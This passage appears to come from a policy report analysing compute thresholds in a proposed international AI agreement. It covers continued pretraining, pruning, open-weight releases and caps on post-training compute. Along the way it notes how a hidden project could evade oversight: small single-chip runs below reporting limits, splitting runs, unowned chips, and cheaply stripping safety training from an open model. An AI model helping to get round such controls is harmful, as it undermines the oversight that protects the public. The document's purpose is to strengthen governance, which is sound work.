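The team trained Italia 10B on another 503 billion tokens, with more mathematics and technical writing than before. A quarter of this text was instructions with answers. The largest updates were about a fifteenth of the usual size for a new model. The team then fine-tuned the model on 12.3 billion tokens of instructions and reasoning traces, for slightly more than one pass.

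| Stage | Tokens processed | Compute (FLOP) | Share of original pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pretraining | 9 trillion | 5.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 100% |
| Continued pretraining | 503 billion | 3.0 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 5.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.9 billion | 8.3 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 0.15% |

Continued pretraining took an estimated 3.0 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which is one-eighteenth as much compute as the original pretraining and 36 times as much as fine-tuning. Calculating from chip time, about 77,000 A100-hours at 35% utilisation, gives the same total.

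MIRI's draft treats any training of a pre-agreement model as post-training, so a run like this would fall under the 10<sup>23</sup> limit, not the 10<sup>24</sup> one. The run would use less than a third of that limit but would need approval. Sixteen H100s could do that much computation in three to eight weeks.

It's unclear how much knowledge the extra text added, because Angarano and colleagues didn't report a version that skipped this stage. Domyn-Small's later progress suggests that missing knowledge wasn't its only problem. After supervised fine-tuning, it scored 35.9 on GPQA Diamond's science questions. Reinforcement learning and training on pairs of better and worse answers raised the score to 50.0. As in Ren and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-14B, most of the extra correct answers probably came from knowledge the model already had.

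The finished model did much worse on hard mathematics than the 7B reasoning version of Olmo 3. Angarano and colleagues attribute this partly to unfinished reinforcement learning and partly to the 2024 base model, which predates pretraining methods designed for reasoning. Yet the Olmo base model used less than half as much pretraining compute as Italia 10B. The comparison is imperfect because the Olmo model also wrote almost three times as many tokens per reasoning problem. Still, it suggests that a project with a poor base model might gain more from switching to a newer open one than from spending months trying to fix the one it has.

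### Cutting a large model down

Sometimes an open model has the right knowledge but is too large to run or fine-tune. A developer can shrink it by pruning, which means estimating which layers, or which rows and columns of the parameter matrices, contribute least to the model's output and removing them. Pruning damages the model, so the developer retrains what remains. Unlike a distilled student, a pruned model inherits parameters from the larger model, so it doesn't have to learn everything from that model's text.

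Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, tested how much pretraining this saves. They pretrained a model with the design of Llama 3.1 8B on 200 billion tokens, pruned it to about 4.5 billion parameters, and retrained it on 50 billion more tokens. They also trained models of the smaller size from random parameters. The table gives average accuracy on eight tests of common sense, science and logic for two pruning methods, narrowing (which shrinks every layer) and shortening (which removes half the layers).

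| Training of the 4.5B model | Compute (FLOP) | Narrowed design | Shortened design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, 50 billion tokens | 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 59.9 | 60.7 |
| Pruned start, 50 billion tokens | 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 66.3 | 64.4 |
| Random start, 250 billion tokens | 6.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 67.5 | 66.2 |

The pruned models came within two points of models trained from scratch with five times as much compute. Setting individual parameters to zero worked even better. The best model made this way scored 68.1, compared with 67.2 for the same design trained from scratch on 250 billion tokens. However, ordinary chips run such models little faster than the original.

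Pruning saves a hidden project compute only if somebody else has already trained the large model. Pretraining that model took 9.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, about 60% more than training the small model from scratch on 250 billion tokens.

Pruning also saves less as more parameters are removed. When Xu and colleagues removed 81% of the parameters, the pruned model was hardly better than one trained from random weights. Pruning Kimi K3.1 Pro to 8 billion parameters would remove 99.7%, so these results don't suggest that a small team could make a good small base model from the largest open ones. The tests were also fairly easy and didn't measure long reasoning.

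One commercial model benefited from fairly deep pruning. Preferred Networks' *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes removing about three quarters of a 31B Japanese-focused model to make an 8B one. During retraining, the smaller model learned to match the probabilities the larger one gave to its 128 most likely next tokens. It scored 63.5 on MMLU, a general knowledge test, compared with 57.3 for the company's earlier 8B model, made without pruning or distillation. In programming, the pruned model tied with the earlier one on one test and scored nine points lower on another. Qwen2.5-7B, which is free to download, scored 74.2 on MMLU.

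A project that has to repair or shrink an existing base model therefore needs part of the compute of a pretraining run, about 6% to 20% in these examples. That could delay a project with a small cluster by weeks or months, but not by years.

### When a project has to pretrain from nothing

If no usable weights exist, the project must pretrain the whole base model, and the argument that pretraining is the bottleneck fully applies. The pretraining recipes that use the least compute rely on text written by existing models, and that text might be unavailable too.

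This is unlikely for models that are already public. The weights of the top open models take up around a terabyte, according to Barnett, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and Qwen2.5-7B takes up about 15 gigabytes. Governments could order websites to remove the files, but they couldn't recall copies people had already downloaded. Verifying that someone has deleted every copy of a model is an unsolved problem. If a developer had shared weights with only a few people, authorities might stop the weights from spreading, but would still struggle to confirm that nobody had made another copy.

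A shortage of pretrained base models is much more plausible at the frontier. The best published models are a few months behind the best closed ones, and under MIRI's draft nobody could legally train a much stronger base model to publish. Published models would then stay near their level when the agreement began. To go well beyond that level, a newcomer might need a new pretraining run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP or more, which would take 20 years on 16 H100s even under MIRI's optimistic assumptions. A faster run would need hundreds or thousands of chips, which are harder to buy and hide.

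Pretraining would hold back an established developer much less than an ambitious newcomer, even though established developers are the most able to build a stronger model. A company or government that had trained a frontier model before the agreement could keep a private copy, and inspectors couldn't prove that it hadn't. Its hidden project would then start from a base model better than any public one. Barnett recommends monitoring any developer that has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, even if it says it has deleted the weights.

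### Restricting future releases

Governments could try to keep the stock of open models from improving by restricting the release of new weights. Under MIRI's draft, this would matter most before the agreement takes effect, because the training ban would afterwards limit what anyone could release. Any model published before then would stay exempt permanently. A long negotiation could increase the number of exempt models by giving developers a reason to publish before the deadline.

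The United States would have to change its policy to restrict the export of open-weight models, which *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes it does not do. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that in 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, found that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights but recommended building the capacity to monitor them and act. It also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI favor keeping frontier models closed, while Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face favor openness.

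Much of the harm would fall on research. The s1, LIMO and OpenThoughts experiments all started from open Qwen models, and outsiders can't repeat such work on a closed model unless its owner cooperates. Companies that run models on their own hardware would also lose access to improvements.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open weights doesn't achieve its aim, because users can also remove safety training from closed models whose owners offer fine-tuning as a service. This objection is weaker when the concern is a hidden project, because the owner of a closed model can record each fine-tuning job, refuse it or end the customer's access. Developers who release open weights have no such control once someone has downloaded them.

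The lag between countries is a more serious problem. If the United States alone had restricted releases, it could have kept Ergo off the internet, but Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about three months closer to the frontier, would still be available. A restriction can slow a hidden project only if China joins, and even then the project could use everything published earlier.

### Lowering the post-training cap

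An agreement could leave the weights in circulation and restrict what people do with them. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, MIRI's draft is the only one that would ban post-training above a stated amount of compute. But its limit is too high to stop any of DeepSeek's distillation runs. The table shows what lower limits would stop and how long a single H100 would need to reach them, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation.

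| Post-training limit (FLOP) | Examples it would stop | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>22</sup> | Continued pretraining of Domyn-Small and Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 10 months |
| 10<sup>21</sup> | Distillation of DeepSeek's 32B and 70B students | 1 month |
| 10<sup>20</sup> | Distillation of DeepSeek's 7B student | 3 days |

A limit of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would ban adding large amounts of knowledge to an old base model but still allow nearly all ordinary fine-tuning. It would also ban projects like Domyn's, whose purpose is harmless. The draft already requires approval for these runs, so an outright ban adds little unless inspectors are likely to approve dangerous ones by mistake.

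The cap would have to be 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP or lower to stop distillation itself, and even a cap of 10<sup>20</sup> would allow the s1 run, which used about 10<sup>19</sup>. A cap that low would cover a great deal of routine commercial work, and a person with one chip could exceed it over a long weekend. Some harmful changes take even less compute. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a 70B Llama model for under $200. The cap can therefore limit large additions to a model, but it can't realistically prevent small changes in how the model behaves.

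The limit needs careful wording wherever it is set. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of MIRI's text on the website If Anyone Builds It, applies the limit to "any post-training run" and doesn't specify whether successive runs on one model count together. Counting all further training of the same model together would close this gap, but every developer would have to keep a record of where its model came from.

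### Monitoring smaller runs

Governments could also allow smaller runs but require developers to report them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests keeping secure logs of training runs and capping compute for any work without them. Logging would still allow most legitimate uses and could help investigators trace a dangerous model afterwards. It could also show whether a developer had split a large run into several small ones.

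The main drawback of lowering the reporting level to 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP is administrative, because inspectors would have to deal with many ordinary fine-tuning jobs. MIRI set the level at 10<sup>22</sup> so that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident. Under the earlier draft, a run would be approved automatically if the agency didn't respond within 30 days, though the agency could extend that period. An overloaded agency would therefore either let runs through unread or delay harmless research. The current draft requires explicit approval, so a backlog would mainly delay researchers.

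A hidden project wouldn't report its training runs or keep official logs of its chip use. Governments can monitor small runs only on hardware they have found, and perhaps a million AI chips have no known owner. Tracking those chips would do more to limit hidden distillation than lowering the reporting threshold, though a run that needs only one chip for a few days could still go undetected.
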